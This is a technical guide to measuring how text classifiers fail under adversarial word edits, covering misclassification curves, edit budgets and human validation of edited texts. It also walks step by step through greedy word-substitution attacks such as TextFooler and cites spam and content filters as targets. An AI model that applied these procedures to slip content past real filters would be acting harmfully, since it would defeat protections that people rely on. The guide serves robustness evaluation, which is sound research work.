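# Misclassification curves against edit budgets: reporting the adversarial robustness of text classifiers

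## What the curve shows and where it came from

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels e-mail as spam or legitimate, a sentiment classifier labels a film review as positive or negative, and a topic classifier files a news story under sport, business or world affairs. Developers usually evaluate a classifier on a test set, a collection of texts whose correct labels are known. The share of these texts that it gets wrong is its clean error, called "clean" because nobody has altered the texts.

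But people do alter texts. Spammers, for example, disguise the words that filters look for and pad their messages with harmless ones. An adversarial edit is a change chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly, while a human reader would still give the text its original label. Changing one word can be enough. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library for testing classifiers with such edits, gives an example. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labelled the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. With "spotless" in place of "perfect", the same classifier labelled it negative with 100% confidence.

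The program that found "spotless" is an attack, a procedure that searches for edits that make the classifier wrong. Here, an edit is the replacement of one word. Some testers count changed characters or deleted words instead, so their numbers are not comparable with counts of replaced words.

### Why robustness needs a number

The BERT classifier labels that phrase correctly with no edits allowed but fails with one, so whether it is robust depends on the number of edits allowed. The same holds for a whole test set, where a robustness figure means little without that number. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) reports a search for harmful word substitutions in film reviews. Against one classifier, the search succeeded on 43.8% of texts with two substitutions, 52.0% with three and 57.5% with four. These are estimates from random replacements,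 because there are quickly too many possible combinations to try them all.

Some reports leave out the edit limit. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) defines a robustness score as 1 minus the fraction of attack attempts that succeed, with no edit limit in the formula. But one of the study's attacks, BERTAttack, keeps replacing words until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of replacements. Raising that maximum can lower the score but never raise it, even though the classifier hasn't changed. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by allowing the attacker exactly one word substitution, but it doesn't measure robustness to two substitutions.

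A misclassification curve shows the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong within each edit budget k, the largest number of edits allowed. The horizontal axis gives k, and the vertical axis gives the share.

### Reading the curve

The whole curve comes from one number per text, the edits to flip, written K. K is the fewest edits with which the attack flipped a correct prediction to a wrong one. It is 0 if the classifier gets the text wrong before any edit, and infinity if no permitted edits can flip the prediction.

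K depends on the attack as well as the classifier. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) defines a maximum robustness radius, the largest number of word substitutions that the classifier can withstand on a given text. A perfect search would flip the prediction with one substitution more than this radius. A real search may need several more substitutions, or may not find a flip at all.

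With N texts in the test set, three quantities follow:

- The misclassification curve is M(k) = (number of texts with K ≤ k) / N. Its value at zero, M(0), is the clean error.
- Robust accuracy is 1 − M(k), the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right at budget k.
- The attack success rate F(k) is the share of initially correct texts that the attack flipped with at most k edits. In terms of the curve, F(k) = (M(k) − M(0)) / (1 − M(0)), as long as the classifier got at least one text right.

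The last two differ in their denominators. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) computes success only on correctly classified texts, so that accuracy on unedited texts does not distort the comparison. That is sensible for comparing attacks, but someone deploying the classifier also cares about its errors on unedited texts, which F(k) leaves out.

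Suppose a tester attacks 200 film reviews with up to five edits per review. The classifier gets 20 reviews wrong before any edits. The total rises to 90 with up to two edits and 140 with up to five, so M(0) is 10%, M(2) is 45% and M(5) is 70%. At two edits, robust accuracy is 55% and the attack success rate is 38.9%, because the attack flipped 70 of the 180 reviews that the classifier originally got right.

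A point on the curve means, for example, that with at most two word replacements per review, this attack leaves the classifier wrong on 45% of reviews. The curve never falls as k grows, because an attacker with a budget of three edits can stop at two. The height of the step at each k is the share of texts that the attack needs exactly k edits to flip.

The left end of the curve is the clean error, the misclassification rate before any edits. Two classifiers' curves can start at the same error rate and separate after the first edit, or start at different rates and meet later.

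The curve ends on the right at the cap B, the largest budget at which the tester ran the search. In the invented example, B is five and the curve reaches 70% there. The remaining 60 reviews are failures, meaning texts that the classifier labeled correctly at the start and that the attack did not flip within the cap. Some of them might flip with a sixth edit, and a better search might have flipped some with three. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) makes the second point about its own results, noting that accuracy under a search that does not try everything is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

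### A changed answer and a wrong answer

Some testers count the texts on which the classifier's answer changes, while others count the texts on which its answer is wrong. The two counts match for texts that the classifier got right before any edits, since any new answer is wrong. They differ only on texts that it got wrong from the start.

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measures the edit budget by the number of changes. Its vertical axis is labelled accuracy but shows how often the model's answer on the edited text matches its own answer on the original. Every model therefore starts at 100%, however inaccurate it is. For example, a recurrent network that sorted Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics was right on 70.84% of test texts, so its misclassification curve would start at 29.16%. A reader who took the plotted quantity for ordinary accuracy would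 overestimate the network's accuracy by 29 percentage points before the first edit.

Some corrections also count as successful attacks. When there are only two labels, as with positive and negative reviews, any change to a wrong answer makes it correct.

Nobody can fully undo this afterwards from the published plot, although the clean error narrows things down. Let C(k) be the share of all texts whose answer changed within k edits. If the attack changed none of the initially wrong texts, every change was a new error, and M(k) equals M(0) + C(k). If it changed as many of them as possible, M(k) is only the larger of M(0) and C(k). The truth lies between:

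max(M(0), C(k)) ≤ M(k) ≤ min(1, M(0) + C(k))

If an attack changed half of the Yahoo! network's answers, the share it got wrong could be anywhere from 50% to about 79%. That range is too wide to be much use. An easy fix is to keep the true label with each text and compare the network's answers with it.

The ambiguity is old. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, remark in a footnote that papers often require the original input to be classified correctly, but that some accept any change in the model's answer. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, name both versions. Their "robustness curve" compares each answer with the true label, so it starts at the ordinary error rate. Their "margin curve" compares each answer with the model's original answer, so it starts at zero. A misclassification curve is a robustness curve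 that counts edits instead of measuring the distance between inputs.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) still uses the looser definition, counting any changed prediction as a success. With at most 100 model queries per text, the attack reached a 93.5% success rate on Yahoo topic classification against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that had not been trained for the task. The perturbation rate, the number of edits divided by the number of words, was 1.1%. After the model was fine-tuned on the task, the success rate fell to 46.2%. If the 93.5% covers only texts that the model initially classified correctly, it is an attack success rate in the sense of F(k). If it covers all texts, some successes may be corrections of the model's errors, which are more common without training for the task.

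### Where the curve came from

An early version of the curve for text came from spam filtering. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) tests eight filters against a spammer who knows exactly how they work. The filters were of two linear types, each with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word present, so the spammer's best attack is easy to compute. The spammer goes through the words from the heaviest weight down, inserting those that suggest legitimate mail and disguising those that suggest spam, until the budget runs out. The plots show detection performance, measured at false-alarm rates of up to 10%, against the maximum number of words the spammer could modify.

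The eight filters performed very similarly when no words were modified, so a test on unedited mail alone would have given a designer no reason to choose one over another. Under attack, their performance declined at very different rates. Depending on the filter, it took 30 to 50 modified words for performance to drop to zero and every spam message to get through. A logistic regression filter with 20,000 words clearly outperformed the rest at every budget.

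Yang and colleagues applied the same kind of plot to neural networks in 2018. Their Greedy Attack first blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the model's answer depends on them. It then replaces the top k one after another, each time choosing the substitute that makes a changed answer most probable. The substitutes came from the 500 most frequent words and did not have to be synonyms. In one review, replacing "better" with "must" changed the label from negative to positive. For a character-level network, the attack replaced characters instead.

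Yang and colleagues reported that this character-based network, which sorted news stories into four topics, did no better than random selection after five characters were changed. Its accuracy on unedited stories was 90.09%. Random selection among four equally common topics would agree about 25% of the time, so about 75% of answers had changed. If we treat each story's result after five changes as its result within five changes, the inequality above puts M(5) between roughly 75% and 85%, so the main finding holds under the changed definition.

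Their film-review network did even worse. Replacing two words lowered its agreement by 75%, to about a quarter, in a task where a coin toss would agree half the time. Agreement can fall below chance because the attacker picks the edits after seeing how the model responds. The edits affected human readers much less. On a sample of successfully attacked reviews, the accuracy of a majority vote among three people fell by 10.5% after the greedy edits. Some of those edits presumably changed the review's meaning, so a "wrong" answer to the edited text may not be an error.

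Researchers came to recommend the plot in work on image classifiers, where an attacker adjusts pixels and the budget is the size of the adjustment. Evaluations at the time commonly reported accuracy at one or a few chosen sizes. In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues called the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget one of the most useful diagnostics for a defence. One of its uses was to expose broken attacks. If an attack succeeds less often as the budget grows, or still fails on some inputs when the budget is unlimited, that suggests a faulty search. In July 2019, Göpfert and colleagues argued that any single perturbation size is a somewhat arbitrary choice and that robustness is better treated as a function of size.

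By December 2019, Dong, Fu and colleagues had made such curves their main way of reporting results in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which covered 15 attacks and 16 models. They found that the ranking of two defences could depend on the budget. They also drew a second curve, with the number of search steps or queries on the horizontal axis, which measures how hard the attacker must work rather than how much of the input the attacker may change. The literature uses "budget" for both, and in *PivotAttack* it means queries.

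Adapting the curve from images to text is mostly simple. Pixel changes can be any size, but edits come in whole numbers, so the curve has steps instead of being smooth. Similar plots still appear, sometimes with a percentage on the horizontal axis. For example, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) shows accuracy falling as the percentage of deleted words rises.

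To produce a curve that others can check, a tester first defines what counts as an edit and sets a cap on edits. The tester then runs the attack on every correctly classified text and records one result for each text in the test set, including those misclassified before any edits and those on which the attack failed. The tester uses these records to plot the curve, estimate its uncertainty, and then compute any summary number.

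## Deciding what counts as an edit and how many to allow

Defining an edit means choosing the operations that the attacker may use, the unit in which to count them and the replacements to allow.

### Words, tokens and characters

Many attacks only replace words, so the original and edited texts have the same length. The number of positions at which they differ is the Hamming distance. If the attacker may also insert and delete words, the positions no longer line up, and the usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, often called edit distance. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

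Both distances need a unit. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) defines an edit as deleting, inserting or substituting one token, which is a run of characters such as a word or part of a word. It splits texts at the spaces, so its tokens are whole words. Many classifiers split words further. In an example from the code of TextAttack, the testing library, "embedding" becomes the three tokens "em", "bed" and "ding".

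In an invented example, an attacker changes a topic classifier's input from "The talk covers each layer in detail" to "The short talk covers each embedding in detail" by inserting one word and replacing another.

| Measure | Edits |
|---|---|
| Hamming distance in words | undefined, because the lengths differ |
| Levenshtein distance in words | 2 |
| Levenshtein distance in tokens | 4 |
| Levenshtein distance in characters | 14 |

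The token count assumes that "embedding" is three tokens and every other word is one, so replacing "layer" with "embedding" takes one substitution and two insertions. The character count is six for "short" and its space, plus eight to turn "layer" into "embedding".

TextAttack's limit on changed words uses yet another count. It compares the two texts word by word, position by position, and stops at the end of the shorter one. For this sentence the count is six, because the inserted "short" shifts every later word. Words added at the end aren't counted, so an attacker could append a whole paragraph even under a limit of one edit. These problems don't arise when an attack only swaps one word for another. For other attacks, the Levenshtein distance function in the same file is safer. Both functions compare the final text with the original, so if a search replaces "great" with "fine" and later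 "fine" with "good", they count one edit.

The type of edit also limits what a certificate covers. A certificate is a proof that no permitted set of up to k edits changes the prediction on a given text. As Huang and colleagues point out, a certificate that covers only substitutions no longer holds once a single word is inserted. Certificates for the same number of edits can also cover different numbers of texts. On a set of spam e-mails, Huang and colleagues' method and an older one, RanMASK, both certified a median of six edits. RanMASK certifies only substitutions, and its median certificate covers about 10^37.5 texts. The newer method also certifies insertions and deletions, and its median certificate covers at least 10^38.7 texts, about 15 times as many.

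The unit used to count edits matters just as much. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a testing toolkit, RobTest, that measures typing errors by malicious users as the share of characters changed, and those by ordinary users as the share of words changed, with one changed character in each word. Human annotators accepted 6% of the edited texts as valid when half the characters were changed, compared with 82% when half the words were changed.

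### A count or a percentage

An absolute budget allows every text the same number of edits, while a relative budget allows a share of its words. The two diverge quickly when lengths vary:

| Budget | 10-word text | 200-word text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 edits | 3 edits (30% of words) | 3 edits (1.5% of words) |
| 10% of words | 1 edit | 20 edits |

The choice between counts and percentages can even reverse which text looks easier to flip. If the short text flips after two edits and the long one after six, the short text flips first on an axis of counts, but the long one flips first on an axis of percentages, at 3% against 20%. Real test sets differ in length by similar factors. Among those that Huang and colleagues used, AG-News items averaged 38 words and SatNews articles 385, so three edits are about 8% of an average AG-News item and less than 1% of an average SatNews article.

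A percentage of a text's length is rarely a whole number, so the tester needs a rounding rule. The one in TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints* rounds up:

allowed edits = ⌈p × n⌉

Here p is the percentage and n is the number of words in the shorter of the two texts. At 10%, a four-word text gets one edit, which is a quarter of its words, and an 11-word text gets two, or 18%. Rounding up gives even a very short text at least one edit, however small the percentage. Rounding down at 10% would give texts of fewer than ten words no edits, so their classification could never flip.

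With a 7% limit, the code allows eight edits to a 100-word text, not seven, because computers store 7% as a number slightly above 0.07. A limit of 0% turns the check off instead of forbidding edits. A tester can set an absolute limit as well as a percentage, and the edited text must then satisfy both.

Readers cannot reliably use published averages to convert between a budget set as a percentage of words and one set as a number of words. In an example from TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, successful attacks changed 15.5% of words on average, and the texts averaged 18.97 words. Multiplying the two gives about three words per text, but the actual average number of words changed may differ, because the average length includes texts that the attack did not flip and the average percentage gives short texts as much weight as long ones.

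A count suits an attacker whose effort or risk grows with every change. It also suits tasks in which a word or two can decide the label, as in short film reviews. A percentage suits tasks in which the evidence accumulates over the whole text, such as recognising machine-written prose. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, worked out how much editing such detection can survive. In their model, the preceding few words determine the probabilities of the next one, and an adversary replaces a share ε of the machine's words with anything at all. Reliable detection is impossible once

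ε ≥ 1 − e^(−D)

where e^D is the largest factor by which the machine favours any word compared with the most similar human writer. If that factor is 1.25, the threshold is 20%, whether the text has 200 words or 2,000. Below the threshold, the best test's errors shrink towards zero as texts get longer. Above it, the edited text can match human writing exactly, and no detector can do better than guessing. A misclassification curve for a detector would say nothing about its quality beyond that point.

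A percentage cap also stops the search after fewer edits on short texts than on long ones, which complicates any curve plotted against the number of edits.

### Which replacements to allow

A limit of one replaced word doesn't specify which replacements are allowed. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) distinguishes constraints that apply before a change from limits on the distance between the original and the edited text. An attack might take substitutes only from a synonym dictionary such as WordNet, or it might use a language model to find words that fit the gap. A language model easily produces opposites, since "good" and "bad" fit the same gaps. A part-of-speech rule lets only a noun replace a noun. A similarity threshold uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences so that similar meanings get similar lists. An edit passes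 if its similarity score, which is at most 1, meets the threshold.

Each rule limits the edits an attacker can make. With a perfect search, a stricter rule lowers the curve or leaves it unchanged, because the looser rule already permits every edit the stricter one does. The curve can therefore drop even though the classifier and the axis label stay the same.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how large this effect can be. They ran TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for similar ones until the classifier fails, against classifiers built on BERT. Then they kept the search and tightened the rules. They raised the similarity thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, values they chose from human ratings of whether the meaning survived. They also added a grammar checker. Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage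 points across five data sets. The three sets of reviews show which rule did most of the work:

| Reviews | TextFooler's own rules | Strict rules | Strict rules without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp businesses | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes films | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |

Dropping the grammar checker instead changed the result by about one point. The same Yelp classifier can therefore look nearly immune to attack or nearly defenceless, depending on one threshold.

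Loose rules can also make an attack's search method look better than it is. The TextFooler paper reported higher success rates than an older attack, GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, with rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

### Whether edited texts keep their labels

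The strict rules were meant to prevent edits that change a text's meaning. In one positive film review, TextFooler had turned "riveting" into "baffling" and a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed to negative, which counted as a successful attack, even though many human readers would also have judged the edited review negative.

M(k) measures errors correctly only while the original label still fits the edited text. With enough replacements, an attacker can turn any review into any other, including one with a different label, so even a perfect classifier could be counted as wrong on every review. The larger k is, the more evidence a report should give that the edited texts have kept their labels.

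In the invented example of 200 film reviews, the attack flipped 120 with up to five edits. Suppose that the original label is no longer correct for 30% of those edited reviews. Removing these 36 flips lowers M(5) from 70% to 52%. The correct figure may be somewhat higher, since a search that rejected invalid edits might have found valid ones for some of the 36.

Human studies give an idea of how common such cases are. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews edited by nine word-level attacks. Participants chose the correct label for 71.9% of the edited reviews and 88.8% of unedited ones. The comparison is essential because people disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unedited reviews. Accuracy varied widely between attacks, from 85.9% for TextFooler to 55.4%, barely better than chance, for BAE and CLARE, which take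 their substitutes from a language model.

In the ratings that Morris and colleagues collected, people were on average unsure whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning. This is consistent with TextFooler's good result, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive. A misclassification curve depends only on the label, so the strict rules probably exclude many flips that should count, and a drop of more than 70 points is probably a larger correction than a sentiment curve needs.

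Chen and colleagues set a higher bar in their RobTest study: the label had to survive, and so did the meaning of the passages that justify it. On average, 25.5% of samples from an attack using language-model substitutes were valid, 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from a typing-error attack. These averages describe heavy editing. They match, to within half a point, the mean of the study's results at 10%, 30%, 50% and 80% of the text changed. The full results, with look-alike letters (such as "ŝ" for "s") added, show how validity depends on the amount of editing:

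| Share changed | Synonyms | Language-model substitutes | Typing errors | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 44% | 94% | 98% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% | 26% | 94% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% | 6% | 86% |
| 80% | 14% | 6% | 2% | 70% |

The share refers to words in the first two columns of results and to characters in the last two. Each figure comes from 50 successful edits and a vote among three annotators. A cap of around 10% would remove most of the invalid samples produced by typing errors. No cap would do this for synonyms, because more than half of the samples were already invalid at 5%, so that attack needs better replacement rules. The share of text changed also predicted the annotators' verdicts better than grammar errors, sentence similarity or perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model), so RobTest's final score gives more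 weight to lighter edits.

Human annotation is slow, and Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced most of it with an automatic check in *DecisionRobust*. They tested decision models, which choose among options supplied with each request. They built the edits against one such model, Jev, and gave the same edits to five others. Two outside language models then answered each edited task without seeing the reference answer, and an attack passed the check only if both still gave that answer.

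| Model | Raw success | Checked success |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

The check removed 42% to 74% of the successes and changed the ranking. Bosun ranks first of the six for robustness on the raw figures but fifth on the checked ones. The task also matters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, TextFooler's success against Jev fell from 83.8% to 6.9%. Replacing one word in an exam question can easily change the right answer.

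The checked rates may be too low because they exclude edits that preserve the label but also fool an outside model. The benchmark also pools edits to characters, words and whole sentences without an edit budget, so a tester cannot use its results to find the k at which labels start to be wrong.

### Attackers who need not hide

Some researchers think the field worries too much about keeping edits subtle. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security tests should follow the goals of real attackers. Someone who wants to get an abusive message past a content filter doesn't care whether readers notice odd spelling, as long as they still understand it. Similarly, Morris and colleagues point out that people who download a pirated PDF know somebody has altered it and don't mind.

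The look-alike letters in the RobTest study support this view. They are obvious to any reader, yet 86% of the edited texts were still valid with half of the characters changed. For this kind of attack, results can be meaningful even at budgets so large that a synonym attack would no longer produce valid texts. The same is true when spammers pad a message with harmless words, since the advertisement stays intact.

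But not every attacker can edit so freely. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, reply that phishing e-mails and fake reviews have to get past a filter and then look plausible to a person. Conspicuous edits can make these attacks fail, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants identified 60.3% of edited texts as computer-altered.

Whether edits must go unnoticed therefore depends on the attacker. But edits must always preserve the text's true label, because a filter that lets an insult through only after it has been turned into a compliment is working correctly.

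### Setting and stating the cap

The cap B should come from evidence about the edited texts, not from the point at which the curve reaches an impressive height. A tester can set it as follows:

- Choose the operation, the unit and the replacement rules to fit the attacker in question, and use the same ones for every classifier in a comparison.
- Run a pilot attack and collect flipped texts at several budgets. Mix them with unedited texts and ask people to label them all without showing them the original labels.
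- Set the cap at the largest budget at which people label edited texts about as accurately as unedited ones. Decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable. Fifty texts per budget give a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so a finer tolerance needs more.
- If the labels fail after one or two edits, tighten the replacement rules instead of lowering the cap further.
- Keep runs with very large budgets, which help to expose a broken attack, out of the main curve.

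The report should then give the cap together with everything a reader needs to interpret it. For a percentage, that includes the rounding rule and the lengths of the texts. For the invented film reviews, the statement might read:

An edit replaces one word with a WordNet synonym of the same part of speech. The edit count is the number of word positions where the edited review differs from the original. Each review can have at most five edits, regardless of length; the median review has 180 words. Readers chose the original label for 84 of 100 reviews whose predicted label flipped after five edits, and for 88 of 100 unedited reviews.

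## Running the attack and recording one result for each text

Once the edit rules and the cap are set, the tester can attack every text that the classifier gets right. There are too many permitted combinations of edits to try them all. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count (T + 1)^W − 1 edited versions of a text with W words and T substitutes for each word. Even if only five edits are allowed, a 180-word review with ten substitutes per word has about 150 trillion edited versions. An attack can test only a few hundred or a few thousand of them, so the K that it finds depends on which ones it tests.

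### A greedy search, step by step

A greedy search makes the edit that looks best at the moment and never goes back on it. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler this way. It needs the classifier's probabilities but no access to its internals:

1. Send the unedited text to the classifier and note the probability of the correct label.
2. Delete each word in turn and score it by how far the probability drops: score(w) = p(correct label, whole text) − p(correct label, text without w). If the deletion alone changes the prediction, add the rise in the new label's probability.
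3. Rank the words by score and drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
4. Try every permitted replacement for the top word.
5. If any replacement flips the prediction, choose the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the probability most, or leave the word alone if none lowers it. Then go to the next word and repeat from step 4.

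Take an invented review, "A warm and funny film with superb acting", and an invented classifier that gives it a 94% probability of being positive. Each word has three permitted replacements. Without "superb" the probability drops to 71%, without "acting" to 77%, without "funny" to 79%, without "warm" to 85% and without "film" to 93%. The search therefore starts with "superb":

| Word | Best replacement | Positive before | Positive after | Decision |
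|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | excellent | 94% | 91% | keep the replacement |
| acting | performing | 91% | 93% | leave "acting" alone |
| funny | comical | 91% | 66% | keep the replacement |
| warm | cordial | 66% | 38% | flip, so stop |

The edited text is "A cordial and comical film with excellent acting", which a reader would still call positive. The search visited four words and changed three, so K is 3. It took 21 queries: one for the unedited review, eight for the deletions and twelve for the replacements.

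Long texts require many more queries. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues' attack averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 on reviews of about 215. Someone with access to the model's internals can avoid the deletion queries by ranking words with the gradient, which estimates how strongly each word affects the model's error. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for all the words. Yoo and Qi (2021) made this change to TextFooler in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, and the time to attack 1,000 film reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

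### Why greedy search can use too many edits

Two edits would have been enough to make the classifier mislabel the invented review. With "superb" restored, the classifier gives "A cordial and comical film with superb acting" a 49% probability of being positive, so the prediction is still wrong. The search started with "superb" because the deletion scores showed that the classifier relies on that word, but none of the permitted replacements lowered the probability much.

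A fuller greedy search tries every replacement of every remaining word before each edit. Here it would choose "comical" first, which lowers the probability to 75%, and then "cordial", which lowers it to 49%. If it also ignores stop words, it needs 28 queries instead of 21. The gap widens quickly on longer texts, because the number of queries the fuller search needs grows with the square of the text's length.

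Yoo and colleagues compared such searches on Yelp business reviews, using the same WordNet synonyms and the same BERT classifier each time. Beam search, which they included, keeps several promising versions of the text at each step instead of one:

| Search | Attack success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 |
| Fuller greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 |
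| Beam search, eight versions | 67.3% | 9,674 |

Random order did almost as well as deletion ranking, probably because the number of edits was unlimited, so both searches could work through the whole text. A curve of misclassification against the number of edits would probably show a difference between them, since random order uses edits on words that hardly affect the prediction.

Even the fuller search can miss a pair of edits that do little separately but flip the prediction together. A faster search can also need more edits. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacks a classifier by changing characters, and uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible change without querying the classifier on each one. On a poster about the method, Ebrahimi and colleagues report that this search is significantly faster than one that computes each change's effect exactly, but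 needs one more character change on average. The slower search may itself miss the smallest number of edits. If every text needed exactly one more edit, the faster search's attack success rate at budget k would equal the slower one's at k − 1.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows that finding the best set of m edits is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Greedy search has a mathematical guarantee, but only under narrow conditions. If the attack's score is submodular, meaning that an edit adds less the more edits are already in place, a greedy search with m edits achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with m edits.

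Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks, neither of which is BERT. The first is a convolutional network, which scores short windows of words. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, the output weights aren't negative, the network doesn't convert its final scores to probabilities, and the attacker uses only replacements that raise the response of every filter. The second is a recurrent network, which reads word by word and keeps a single number as its memory. Its weights on the memory must be positive, and its activation function must never decrease and must flatten out as its input grows.

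Even where the guarantee holds, it covers how much the score rises, not how many edits a flip takes. Suppose a flip requires the score to rise by ten points and the best two edits achieve exactly that. A greedy search is guaranteed to gain only 6.3 points after two edits, so it may need a third or a fourth.

In Lei and colleagues' experiments, a better search found more misclassifications with the same edit budget. Their method selects up to five influential words at a time and tries combinations of replacements. When each search could change up to 5% of the words, theirs fooled a convolutional classifier on 20.7% of Yelp reviews, compared with 12.7% for a search that replaced one word at a time. With a 20% limit, the rates were 55.9% and 45.0%.

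After the attack flips the prediction, a tester can remove some unnecessary edits with few extra queries by restoring each changed word and checking whether the prediction stays wrong. For the invented review, this takes three more queries and lowers K from 3 to 2.

### Getting the whole curve

If the search stops at the first flip, one run per text gives the whole curve. In the greedy run above, the invented review counts as correct at budgets of zero, one and two, and as wrong from three upwards. This works because the cap doesn't affect the greedy search's path, so its first two edits are the same whether the cap is two or five.

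PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, lacks this property because the share of words it may change depends on how many queries remain. This limit can tighten during the search, so an edit allowed early on may exceed it later.

Other attacks take the budget as an input and are designed to use all of it. For example, to train a more robust classifier quickly, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed the gradient once and applied the top-ranked character changes together. Such an attack doesn't test the versions with fewer changes, so a tester has to run it separately at each budget.

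*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) flips the label first and then reduces the number of changed words. The attack receives only the classifier's label, without probabilities, and deleting one word from a correctly classified text rarely changes that label. So it begins by replacing words at random with near-synonyms until the label flips, however many edits that takes. It then selects up to five changed words at a time, favouring those that seem least important, and either restores each original word or tries another synonym. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new version. It also mixes pairs of flipped versions and carries forward those with the fewest changed words.

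One run of a restoring search also gives the whole curve, because K is the lowest edit count the search reached. But that count depends on the query limit. TextHacker had 2,000 queries per text in the main experiments, and with more queries, a text left at nine edits might have come down to six. Extra queries can therefore lower K even for texts that have already flipped, whereas in a search that stops at the first flip, they can affect only texts that haven't flipped.

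Yu and colleagues counted a flip as a success only if fewer than 25% of the words differed from the original. For a curve, it is better to save the edit count of every flip and apply limits afterwards.

### Repairing a curve that falls

M(k) cannot fall as k grows, but running the attack separately at each budget can still produce a plotted curve that falls. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) points out an example in the published results of an image defence. On handwritten digits, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at a distortion of 0.75 but less than 10% at 1.0.

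In the invented film review, for example, an attack with a budget of two replaces "funny" and "warm", which lowers the probability of a positive label to 49% and flips the prediction. With a budget of three, the attack must also replace "acting" with "performing", which raises the probability to 56% and makes the prediction positive again.

The repair is to look at all the runs for a text, count the words changed in each successful one, and keep the smallest count. Here are five invented reviews that the classifier initially got right, with every successful run using its full budget:

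| Review | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Smallest successful count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flip | flip | flip | 1 |
| B | no flip | flip | no flip | 2 |
| C | no flip | flip | no flip | 2 |
| D | no flip | no flip | flip | 3 |
| E | no flip | no flip | no flip | none |
| Flipped, separate runs | 20% | 60% | 40% | |
| Flipped, after repair | 20% | 60% | 80% | |

This is legitimate because the edited versions of B and C obey the rules at a budget of three. An attacker allowed three edits could run the attack at each budget up to three and use whichever version worked. The repaired curve shows that attacker's results, so the query count should include all the runs.

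Image researchers do the same. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) runs an attack several times with different target distortions and records each image's minimum distortion over all the runs. *RoBIC* (2021), a set of robustness tests, searches for the attack setting that fools the classifier on each image with the least distortion.

Working from the published percentages is not as good. Replacing each value with the highest one so far would give 60% at a budget of three, because the percentages don't show that review D flipped while B and C did not. Smoothing the curve would be even worse, because the result would no longer be a count of texts.

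Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each input to avoid running the attack at every budget, and Dong and colleagues use one in their image benchmark. The search tries a middle budget, then a lower one after a success or a higher one after a failure. This relies on the assumption that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one, which is false whenever the curve falls. If an attack works on a text only at budgets two and five, a binary search with a cap of five tries three, then four, and reports five instead of two. Running the attack at every budget is safer when the cap is this small.

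The repair doesn't make the search any better: review E may still have a flip that none of the runs found.

### What to save for each text

Each text in the test set gets one row, including texts that the attack never touched:

| Field | What to save |
|---|---|
| Identifier | a code that stays the same across classifiers and attacks |
| Length | the number of words before any edit |
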